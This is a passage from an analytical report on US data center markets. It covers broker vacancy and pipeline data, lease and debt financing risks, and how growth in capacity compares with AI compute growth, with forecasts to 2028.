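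That argument has weakened since June, because restrictions now cover established markets too. In July, New York's governor imposed a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centers of 50 MW or more. According to Data Center Frontier, Hillsboro has temporarily stopped new and expanded projects, in a market where only 1.1 MW is vacant. Arizona and Illinois have instead suspended parts of their tax incentives, which makes building more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

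### The 2025 fall in construction

CBRE's pipeline for its eight primary markets fell by nearly 6% between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, its first annual decline since 2020. The Real Deal's *Data center construction dented by permitting, power issues* (2026) took this as a sign that obstacles were slowing the boom. But a pipeline also shrinks when builders finish projects. Adding completions back gives an estimate of how much new construction started:

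net starts = completions + change in pipeline

Canceled projects reduce net starts, as do any that CBRE removes from its count.

| Half-year | Completions (MW) | Change in pipeline (MW) | Net starts (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 1,234 | +2,478 | 3,712 |
| First half of 2025 | 1,232 | −1,107 | 125 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,277 | +751 | 2,028 |
| First half of 2026 | 1,471 | +1,487 | 2,958 |

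Builders kept finishing capacity at the same pace throughout, while new starts almost stopped in early 2025. The figure of 125 MW for those starts is uncertain because CBRE revised some of its data in that survey. But a revision of about 5%, in line with past ones, would be only about 300 MW, too small to explain a fall of 3.6 GW.

CBRE blamed power-related delays for weak construction at the end of 2025, but hesitation among developers and tenants may also have contributed. CBRE's figures show that construction was weakest six months earlier, when JLL described a market unsettled by tariffs, hyperscalers abandoning leases and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Starts then recovered within months, faster than utilities usually add power connections.

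Announcements slowed later in the year. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated that developers added 25 GW to their US plans in the fourth quarter, half as much as in the third (Munis, 2026). CIO Dive described the same 25 GW as construction, which would be more than twice as much as SynMax counted for the whole year.

Data centers take 12 to 18 months to build, so the shortfall in construction starts in early 2025 should reduce completions in the second half of 2026. CBRE expects few completions this year.

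### Why leased capacity may be idle

Tenants now commit to capacity long before they can use it. Batson and Davalos found that most tenants signing leases in mid-2026 were leasing capacity for 2028. A company that waits until it needs the power may find none available, so it has reason to reserve early and reserve extra. In Silicon Valley, tenants also negotiate for the right to expand later.

Fitting out a newly opened building for the tenant's equipment used to take weeks and now takes several months, according to CBRE, and converting an air-cooled hall to liquid cooling can take more than six months. If servers started running an average of six months after CBRE counted their space as occupied, the 1,456 MW absorbed in the first half of 2026, about 14% of all occupied capacity in the eight markets, would have been idle at midyear.

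A breakdown can idle a data center that still counts as occupied. In January 2026, winter weather damaged the liquid cooling at OpenAI's Texas campus and shut down its data centers for a few days, according to PowerStack, Sightline's newsletter.

Few public measurements show how much of their leased capacity tenants use. The best one covers Dominion's whole zone, where metered load in July 2025 implied that data centers were using roughly 63% to 73% of their capacity at the monthly peak. Power use is also an imperfect measure of useful work, because servers draw electricity even when idle.

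Lease terms give another clue to how much leased capacity is used. US tenants have traditionally paid for the electricity their servers used. More leases now have a "take or pay" clause, which charges tenants for at least 60% to 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Typical cloud computing uses 50% to 60% of IT capacity, so a cloud tenant could fall short of most of these minimums. A company training AI at more than 80% of capacity would usually meet them.

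Suppose a tenant reserves 10 MW, draws an average of 5.5 MW and must pay for electricity on at least 70% of its reservation. It pays for 7 MW, 1.5 MW more than it uses. At a hypothetical price of $80 per megawatt-hour, the unused electricity costs about $1.05 million a year. Rent for the same 10 MW would be $19 million to $22 million a year at the rates CBRE reports for large leases in Northern Virginia. The extra charge is only about 5% of the rent, which is unlikely to deter a company that fears running out of space from reserving more than it needs. These clauses suggest that landlords expect some tenants to use much less than they reserve, but they don't show how many tenants do.

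### The dispute over a bubble

Batson and Davalos argue that anyone worried about a bubble should consider JLL's 99% occupancy rate and the largest tenants, which are among the world's most profitable and highly rated companies. JLL has also argued that power shortages keep developers from overbuilding, according to CommercialSearch's *Data Center Industry Sets New Records*.

Most property bubbles end with developers building large amounts of space without tenants, and high occupancy is good evidence that this isn't happening. It is much weaker evidence that the tenants will keep paying, because the buildings would also be full if AI companies were leasing more than they could eventually afford.

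JLL's forecast that vacancy will stay near zero through 2028 also assumes that tenants will honor their leases. About 3.3 GW of its 66 GW pipeline has no committed user. If all of that opened empty but every tenant honored its lease, vacancy would still be only about 3% to 4% of the enlarged inventory.

CBRE, which earns fees from the boom, warns that AI-training companies with "limited operating histories" are driving demand in new regional markets, which puts long leases at risk. Because their portfolios already depend heavily on AI, landlords have begun to favor tenants with stronger credit.

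Lenders charge for this risk. According to Batson and Davalos, a developer with a top-rated hyperscaler as its tenant pays a little over 2 percentage points above benchmark interest rates and can borrow up to 85% of the construction cost. With a weaker tenant, the developer pays another 2 to 3 points and can borrow 70% to 80%. The occupancy rate doesn't reflect this difference between tenants, but lenders remain willing to finance projects with either kind.

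Developers have also turned to high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. They raised about $27.8 billion this way in the first half of 2026. The largest issue, $5.7 billion at 6.25%, will pay for a 430 MW campus in Indiana that the AI cloud company Fluidstack has leased in full.

That comes to $13.3 billion per gigawatt, very close to Epoch AI's estimate for the land, buildings, power and cooling of a new AI site. If the 430 MW is IT power, the bonds may cover nearly the entire cost of the campus without its chips. Interest will be about $356 million a year, or $69 per kilowatt each month. At Northern Virginia rents of $160 to $185, the owner could accept a large cut in rent and still pay the interest, not counting operating costs and debt repayment, but could not leave the campus empty for long.

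At the same cost per gigawatt, $27.8 billion would pay for about 2 GW of buildings, a small part of the 35 GW preleased in JLL's pipeline. Weaker tenants also occupy buildings that developers financed in other ways, so these tenants' total share must be larger.

The companies that buy the chips often borrow too. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) reported that lenders increasingly base these loans on computing contracts that require minimum payments and on the final customer's credit, and less on the neocloud's finances or the chips' resale value. One AI developer's payments may therefore support both a neocloud's chip loan and its rent, and the rent supports the landlord's bonds. If investors stopped funding that developer, all these payments would be at risk.

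The same problem can affect a highly rated tenant. Oracle has leased a Michigan campus for which the developers borrowed $16 billion. Oracle would owe the rent whether or not it had customers for the computing, so its credit protects the lender but doesn't ensure that anyone will use the building.

In an industry survey by the law firm Foley & Lardner, more than 60% of respondents predicted a "strategic correction" by 2030 (*2026 Data Center Development Report*, 2026). Satellite images of working campuses and metered load above PJM's forecast are strong evidence that developers have built most of the gigawatts they report, although a few critics, including the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, question this. It is much less certain whether this capacity will earn enough to repay the debt.

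### What happened after canceled leases

The best-known cancellations involved Microsoft. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled US leases totaling a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later, they said it had abandoned about 2 GW of projects in the United States and Europe, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity.

Two gigawatts was about as much as JLL counted as absorbed in all of North America in the first half of 2025. Yet leased vacancy fell during those months, and the vacant stock in CBRE's eight markets stayed at about 130 MW. This was partly because many of the projects were unbuilt, so canceling them could not create vacant space. Demand also held up, with net new commitments in CBRE's markets 45% higher in the year to mid-2026 than in the year before.

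In 2026, OpenAI and Oracle similarly dropped a proposed expansion of their Texas campus from 1.2 GW to 2 GW after disputes over financing and repeated changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its needs. The developer, Crusoe, lost its expected tenant, but Meta quickly showed interest. OpenAI and Oracle said their agreement for 4.5 GW elsewhere was unchanged.

Both cases support JLL's view that one company pulling back doesn't mean the whole market is shrinking. But they are a limited test, because in each case another very large company was looking for space. Only a few companies can take over hundreds of megawatts at once, and most of them are betting on AI. If they all cut back together, landlords would have nobody to replace them.

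### How late vacancy would reveal a downturn

The collapse of internet companies in 2000 and 2001 was a downturn of that kind. Exodus Communications, one of the largest US data center operators, filed for bankruptcy in September 2001 after many of its start-up customers failed. Those customers had signed contracts and filled space, but they depended on investors to pay their bills. The industry measured data centers by floor area at the time, so vacancy rates from then would be hard to compare with today's. The largest tenants are much stronger financially now, which is the best part of JLL's argument, but the neoclouds and AI developers that rely on outside money look more like Exodus's customers.

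CBRE's mid-2026 figures can show how vacancy might respond today. Suppose all new leasing in the eight markets stopped at that point and builders finished another 2,748 MW over the next year, as they had in the year before. Inventory would reach 13,651 MW. Vacancy would depend on who had already leased the new buildings and whether existing tenants stayed:

| After a year without new leases | Vacant (MW) | Vacancy rate |
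|---|---|---|
| Tenants had already leased everything that opens | 148 | 1.1% |
| 19.6% of what opens has no tenant, the average for the pipeline | 687 | 5.0% |
| Tenants had leased everything that opens, but tenants with 10% of the capacity occupied at the start leave | 1,224 | 9.0% |

In the first case, the vacancy rate would fall from 1.4% to 1.1%, a new record low, even though nobody signed a lease that year. The near future probably resembles that case more than the second, because tenants lease the buildings that open soonest first. They have already leased everything due to open in Northern Virginia in 2026, and more than 90% of what Chicago's developers plan to deliver through 2027. Construction delays would further postpone the effect of a downturn on the vacancy rate.

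Tenant defaults would raise vacancy much faster than a lack of new leases would, but only after the tenants had left. A struggling company might first leave servers idle, sublet space or renegotiate its rent, and CBRE could still count the capacity as occupied.

Most tenants are now signing leases for 2028, so a collapse in leasing today might not produce much empty space for two years. But it would reduce net new commitments and JLL's absorption figure within the same half-year. Higher borrowing costs for projects with weaker tenants could give an earlier warning, because bond prices change daily while brokers publish their surveys only twice a year.

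## Whether capacity growth tracks AI compute

Leasable capacity in CBRE's eight primary markets grew 2.7-fold between the end of 2022 and mid-2026, or 32% a year, which doubles capacity about every 30 months. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute doubled every seven months between 2022 and 2025, about four times as fast. At that pace, AI compute grows 36-fold in three years, whereas leasable capacity in CBRE's markets grew 2.3-fold in the three years to the end of 2025.

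A gap that large doesn't mean the two are unrelated. Data centers hold ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and newer AI chips do more calculations per watt. A formula separates these effects:

AI compute = total power × AI's share of that power × compute per watt

AI compute equals total data center power times AI's share of that power times computing per watt, so their growth factors multiply. If total power rises by half, AI's share doubles and each watt supports a third more computing, AI compute grows fourfold (1.5 × 2 × 1.33).

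### Compute per watt

The largest AI sites provide an estimate of the last term. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and the record for IT power every ten months. Converted to yearly growth:

compute: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.28

power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.30

compute per watt: 3.28 ÷ 2.30 ≈ 1.43

A megawatt at the leading site therefore supported about 43% more AI compute each year. Rounding alone means the yearly gain could be anywhere from 26% to 63%, because "seven months" could mean 6.5 to 7.5 months and "ten months" could mean 9.5 to 10.5.

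Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI give a somewhat lower rate of 33% a year, from about 515 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2023 to 917 two years later. This is only a partial check, because the researchers calculated OpenAI's chips from its power and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling.

Comparing the first and latest record holders directly gives a much higher growth rate. Google's Papillion campus had about 338 H100-equivalents per megawatt in August 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1,184 in November 2026, a gain of about 73% a year. But Papillion was a low starting point, since OpenAI's chips averaged about 643 per megawatt at the end of 2024, almost twice as many.

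The choice of chip can affect a data center's compute per megawatt more than a year of chip progress does. In Epoch AI's late 2026 data, Stargate Abilene has 1,237 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Amazon's New Carlisle campus has 789. An estimate of a site's compute based only on its power could be off by more than half.

### What fills the remaining gap

Dividing growth in AI compute by 1.43 gives the implied growth in the power available to AI chips. The last column shows this implied growth divided by the growth of CBRE's inventory.

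| Period | AI compute | Implied AI power | CBRE inventory | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average, 2023–2025 | 3.3× | 2.3× | 1.32× | 1.75× |
| 2025 | 3.0× | 2.1× | 1.36× | 1.54× |
| Latest year | 2.6× | 1.8× | 1.34× | 1.36× |

(The latest year runs to November 2026 for compute and to mid-2026 for inventory.)

The implied rates agree with *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), which reported that AI data centers' power requirements had roughly doubled every year. Ostrovsky works at Epoch AI and uses much of the same data, so the agreement is more a check of consistency than independent confirmation.

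Capacity that CBRE doesn't count doesn't explain the rest of the gap between CBRE's growth and the faster growth of AI power in 2025. JLL's wider series includes hyperscaler-owned buildings and new regional markets, yet it grew by about 30% that year, more slowly than CBRE's. The missing buildings do explain why CBRE's total is so small.

New regional markets will matter more from now on. JLL's pipeline at mid-2026 was 1.7 times the inventory it had counted six months earlier, while CBRE's was only 0.7 times its own inventory. Batson and Davalos put 77% of JLL's pipeline in new regional markets.

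Chips abroad don't explain the gap either, unless their share is changing. If the US share stayed constant, US compute would triple whenever the world total tripled. Epoch AI's 72% figure is an average for the whole period since 2022, so it can't show whether the share has changed.

The delay between a chip's sale and its operation likewise has little effect on the growth rate of running compute if it stays constant, but a large effect if it lengthens. Going by Epoch AI's estimates for each delay, running compute would have grown about 2.25-fold instead of tripling if the delay had lengthened from one quarter to two during 2025. The evidence on whether it lengthened is mixed. CoreWeave cut its installation time in 2025, but CBRE found that fitting out buildings was taking longer.

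That leaves AI's rising share of data center power as the main explanation. The table applies the formula to 2025, using JLL's wider count for total power. Because the terms multiply, each term's "contribution" is the logarithm of its growth divided by the logarithm of growth in AI compute. The percentages are rounded.

| Term | Growth in 2025 | Contribution | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | 1.30× | 24% | Counted by JLL in the United States and Canada |
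| Compute per watt | 1.43× | 33% | Inferred from the largest AI sites |
| AI's share of power | 1.61× | 44% | Inferred from what remains |
| AI compute | 3.0× | 100% | Estimated from chip sales worldwide |

Only the total power figure comes from a count of data centers. AI's share is a remainder, so errors in any other row carry over into it, including any caused by comparing worldwide chips with North American data centers.

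The result is at least plausible. Assuming a delay of one or two quarters, the AI chips running in the United States at the end of 2025 needed roughly 13 to 17 GW of facility power. At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that is 9 to 14 GW of IT power, or about 24% to 36% of JLL's 39 GW. If AI power had grown 2.1-fold during the year, AI's share a year earlier would have been 15% to 23%.

AI's share can't keep rising at that rate. If it started at 31%, the middle of the calculation, and grew 1.61-fold a year, it would reach 100% in about two and a half years. After that, AI power could grow no faster than total power. With capacity growing 30% a year and compute per watt 43%, AI compute would grow less than 1.9-fold a year. In practice, this limit would start to slow growth sooner, because companies still need data centers for other work.

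### AI's share of workloads and leasing

Published estimates of AI's share measure different things:

| What is measured | Where and when | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Workloads, in GW of capacity | Worldwide, 2025 (JLL) | 23% |
| Electricity used by data centers | United States, published 2026 (EPRI) | 15–25% |
| Leased and hyperscaler-owned capacity | United States and Canada, end of 2025 (calculated above) | 24–36% |
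| Demand from neoclouds and AI companies | North America, 2026 (Steele) | 18% |
| The same plus all hyperscaler demand | North America, 2026 (Steele) | 77% |

JLL divides its 23% into 14% for training and 9% for inference. Its world total for 2025 was about 102 GW, so AI's share is about 23 GW. That is within the 18 to 24 GW that Epoch AI's chip data imply for running chips, and close to the 21 GW of AI demand expected for 2025 in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The match may be partly coincidence, because JLL's capacity figures may not include cooling and Epoch AI's do.

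EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025), written with Epoch AI, gave a far lower estimate. It put US AI power capacity at around 5 GW, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Working back from Epoch AI's later chip data gives about 12 GW for the same month if we assume a one-quarter delay, or about 10 GW if we assume two quarters. Different definitions might explain some of the gap, but a twofold difference suggests that US AI power capacity is poorly known.

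Leasing data can't show whether capacity growth tracks AI compute, because brokers classify tenants by type of company and not by what they run. In 2026, hyperscalers accounted for 59% of demand, neoclouds for 11% and AI companies for 7%, according to Steele. A hyperscaler may use a new building for AI models, for ordinary cloud customers or for both. It may also rent the computers to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose names then never appear on the lease. AI's share of demand is therefore probably higher than the 18% from neoclouds and AI companies, but certainly lower than the 77% that includes hyperscalers.

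Announcements suggest a larger role for AI than leases do. JLL linked OpenAI and Anthropic alone to about 10 GW of projects announced in 2025. Builders completed 9 GW of data center capacity for all uses in the United States and Canada that year. Most of the 10 GW will open over several years.

### How much of the growth AI caused

The simplest test is to compare growth before and after ChatGPT's release. According to JLL, the market for leased capacity grew 20% a year from 2017 to mid-2025, but that average includes the boom. The inventory CBRE tracks grew about 18% a year in the two years before 2023.

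If growth had continued at 18% to 20% a year, CBRE's eight markets would have reached 7.3 to 7.8 GW by mid-2026 instead of 10.9 GW. About half of the capacity they have added since the end of 2022 is therefore above the earlier trend.

JLL's yearly absorption is the longest series on demand, and it gives a less certain answer:

| Year | GW absorbed |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.5 |
| 2018 | 0.8 |
| 2019 | 0.6 |
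| 2020 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 2.1 |
| 2023 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 4.9 |
| 2025 | 5.0 |

(The second half of 2025 was a forecast.)

Absorption rose 75% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of that year. How much of the later growth was unexpected depends on whether the earlier trend includes 2022. Extending the 2017 to 2021 trend gives 7.1 GW for 2023 to 2025, about half of the 13.9 GW in the table. Including 2022 raises the prediction to 11.5 GW, 17% below the table's total. For 2025 alone, the trend that includes 2022 gives 5.0 GW, the same figure JLL expected.

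CBRE's absorption figures have the same problem. Absorption grew 51% a year from 2020 to 2022 and 49% a year from 2022 to 2025, when it reached 2,497.6 MW, according to MBA Newslink's *Data Center Market Set Records Across Indicators in 2025, CBRE Reports*. The growth rate didn't noticeably change after ChatGPT's release. However, tenants could still fill vacant halls in 2021 and 2022, while later growth depended on new construction.

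Construction already under way at the end of 2022 explains much of the early increase. CBRE's pipeline was then 2,109 MW, and inventory grew by only 1,592 MW over the next 18 months, so all of that growth could have come from projects started before ChatGPT's release. The 2022 pipeline equals 31% of the capacity added by mid-2026, so at most about 69% can have come from projects started later.

ChatGPT's release is also a poor dividing line between AI and other demand, because some of the growth before it came from companies already building for AI. ITU cites an estimate that US data centers' AI power rose from 0.4 GW in 2020 to 4.3 GW in 2023.

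AI chips give a more direct measure for 2025. If AI power grew 2.1-fold, the AI chips that began running in the United States that year needed about 5 to 7 GW of IT power, or roughly 55% to 80% of the 9 GW that JLL counted as completed. Some of those chips went into older buildings, so this percentage isn't the share of the new capacity that they used.

AI probably accounted for less than half of capacity growth in 2023 and for most of it by 2025. These estimates measure how much of the new capacity AI uses, which is not quite the same as how much was built because of AI. Power is scarce, so an AI company that takes a new building may be displacing a cloud company that would have leased it. Without AI, growth would have been slower, but some of those buildings would still have been built.

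JLL expects AI's share of data center capacity to keep growing, reaching half of about 200 GW worldwide by 2030. AI capacity would grow from 23 GW to 100 GW and other computing from about 79 GW to 100 GW, so AI would account for nearly four-fifths of the increase.

### Which figures move first

A lease usually comes well before the chips, and electricity use comes after them:

| Event | Usual timing relative to chips running | Main weakness as a signal |
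|---|---|---|
| Tenant signs a lease | About 1 to 2.5 years before | The tenant may cancel, or use the space for something else |
| Construction starts | About 1 to 2.5 years before | Power and equipment delays |
| Builders finish the roof | About 5 months before | Visible only for known sites |
| Chip maker records a sale | 3 to 6 months before | Location often unknown |
| CBRE counts capacity as occupied | Up to 6 months before | Limited by the pace of construction |
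| Site reaches full electricity demand | Up to 3 years after the site opens | Rarely metered publicly |

Vacancy has no fixed place in this order, because it stops responding to demand once a market is full. Absorption in the first half of the year, as measured by JLL, rose from about 5 GW in 2024 to 12.5 GW in 2025 and 25 GW in 2026, based on Steele's comparisons. The vacancy rate JLL reported stayed at 1% from the end of 2024 to mid-2026.

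Prices can still rise with demand when vacancy is too low to fall much further. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year, which it linked to growing demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chip rental prices also reflect demand for AI computing more directly than building rents, which include demand for ordinary servers.

The pipeline looks more useful than vacancy, and CBRE's record allows a test:

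| Date | Pipeline (MW) | Growth in inventory over the next two years (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 2,109 | 2,826 | 1.34 |
| Mid-2023 | 2,288 | 3,566 | 1.56 |
| End of 2023 | 3,078 | 4,258 | 1.38 |
| Mid-2024 | 3,872 | 5,214 | 1.35 |

In all four cases, builders delivered about a third to a half more capacity than was under construction at the start, because they also began and finished other projects within the two years. Multiplying the pipeline by 1.4 would have predicted inventory fairly well.

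That rule is about to fail for the pipeline at the end of 2024, which was 6,350 MW. Builders had added 3,980 MW by mid-2026. To match the pipeline, they would have to add 2,370 MW in the second half of 2026, about 60% more than in any half-year so far, and CBRE expects few completions. Because construction now takes longer, a pipeline of a given size adds less capacity per year. Inventory will grow 30% a year if builders finish the mid-2026 pipeline in two years, but only 23% if completions continue at the past year's pace.

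Construction starts can also wrongly suggest that AI growth is about to slow sharply. New starts in CBRE's markets almost stopped in early 2025, but MSCI property data show that the capacity that broke ground over the full year was more than double the 2024 level and more than ten times the 2020 level. AI compute then grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

### Forecasts one to three years ahead

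Estimating frontier AI compute requires a fourth term in the formula, the share of AI compute that frontier developers use. No property survey measures this share, and it can change without any construction. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Renting it could increase Anthropic's compute by that much without adding any data center capacity.

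Chip sales and developers' power contracts are the best guides to the year ahead. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 and 1.4 GW. Together they would have to add about 7 to 9 GW in one year, nearly as much as builders completed for all purposes in the United States and Canada in 2025. Satellite images can show whether the necessary sites are close to opening. So many of those sites are outside CBRE's markets that its inventory can't show this.

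Capital spending plans are also useful at this range, although it is uncertain how many gigawatts they will produce. JLL estimated that the $710 billion the five largest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026 could support 35 GW of new or refreshed capacity. But JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* (2026) puts average construction costs at $11.3 million per megawatt, plus up to $25 million per megawatt to equip an AI site. At the upper end of those costs, the same budget would pay for about 20 GW. To reach 35 GW, JLL must have assumed that much of the spending would go to cheaper equipment or to existing buildings.

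Leases and pipelines are more useful for forecasting AI compute two to three years ahead, because most of the chips for 2028 don't exist yet, while many of the buildings that will house them are already under construction. Epoch AI used 12 GW as one possible reading of OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027. If compute per watt keeps improving by 43% a year, 12 GW would support about 22 million H100-equivalents, more than chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. OpenAI can't reach that level unless developers are already building most of the sites.

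The same reasoning gives a limit for the whole US industry. Suppose AI chips in the United States used 12 GW of IT power at the end of 2025 and AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. AI power must then grow 1.82-fold a year:

| Year-end | AI power needed (GW) | Added during the year (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12 | – |
| 2026 | 22 | 10 |
| 2027 | 40 | 18 |
| 2028 | 72 | 33 |

Growth at the current rate would require about 56 GW of new capacity from mid-2026 to the end of 2028, starting from 12 GW. Starting from 9 GW would lower the requirement to 42 GW, and starting from 14 GW would raise it to 66 GW. JLL's pipeline is 66 GW, so adding 56 GW is physically possible if builders finish nearly everything on time and AI gets about 85% of it. Neither condition seems safe to assume, since JLL found that more than half of data center projects worldwide faced delays in 2025. Companies could make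 up part of a shortfall by converting older buildings or putting more chips abroad.

Most long-range forecasts imply that growth will slow. At 1.82-fold growth a year, AI power would increase 20-fold by 2030. JLL's forecast implies about a fourfold increase worldwide, and IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centers will triple. Both forecasts could be too low, but given current pipelines, a 20-fold increase would require much more construction after 2028.

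### Whether broker data are worth using

The strongest objection to using CBRE's inventory as a guide to AI compute is that their growth rates moved in opposite directions after 2023. Inventory growth sped up, while Epoch AI estimates that growth in the AI compute sold each quarter slowed from about sixfold to roughly 2.5-fold a year. Three years are too few to establish a pattern.

Forecasters can also project AI computing growth without property data. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that published a detailed scenario of AI development, used expected chip production and improvements in performance per unit of chip area. It started from 10 million H100-equivalents and projected 2.25-fold annual growth, which gives 22.5 million after one year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million for the end of 2025. The match was partly luck, because Epoch AI's estimate that the total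 tripled in 2025 implies that it started lower, at under 7 million, and grew faster than the forecast assumed.

Chip forecasts can't show whether the chips will have power, though, and broker data are hard to replace for that question. JLL's absorption is also the only broker series that grew at close to the pace of AI. It rose fivefold in two years, or 2.2-fold a year, compared with implied growth in AI power of 1.8 to 2.3-fold a year. But two years of similar growth could be a coincidence, tenants won't use most of that capacity until 2028, and some of them will run ordinary cloud services.

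Broker data are therefore useful mainly for checking how much power can be available for AI in two or three years. JLL's data on commitments and the construction pipeline suit that purpose. CBRE's inventory better records what has opened in established markets, and its vacancy rate mainly indicates how hard it will be for a company to find space. The first serious test comes in 2027, when AI compute growth at the current rate would need about 18 GW of new US capacity, twice what JLL counted for all uses in 2025.
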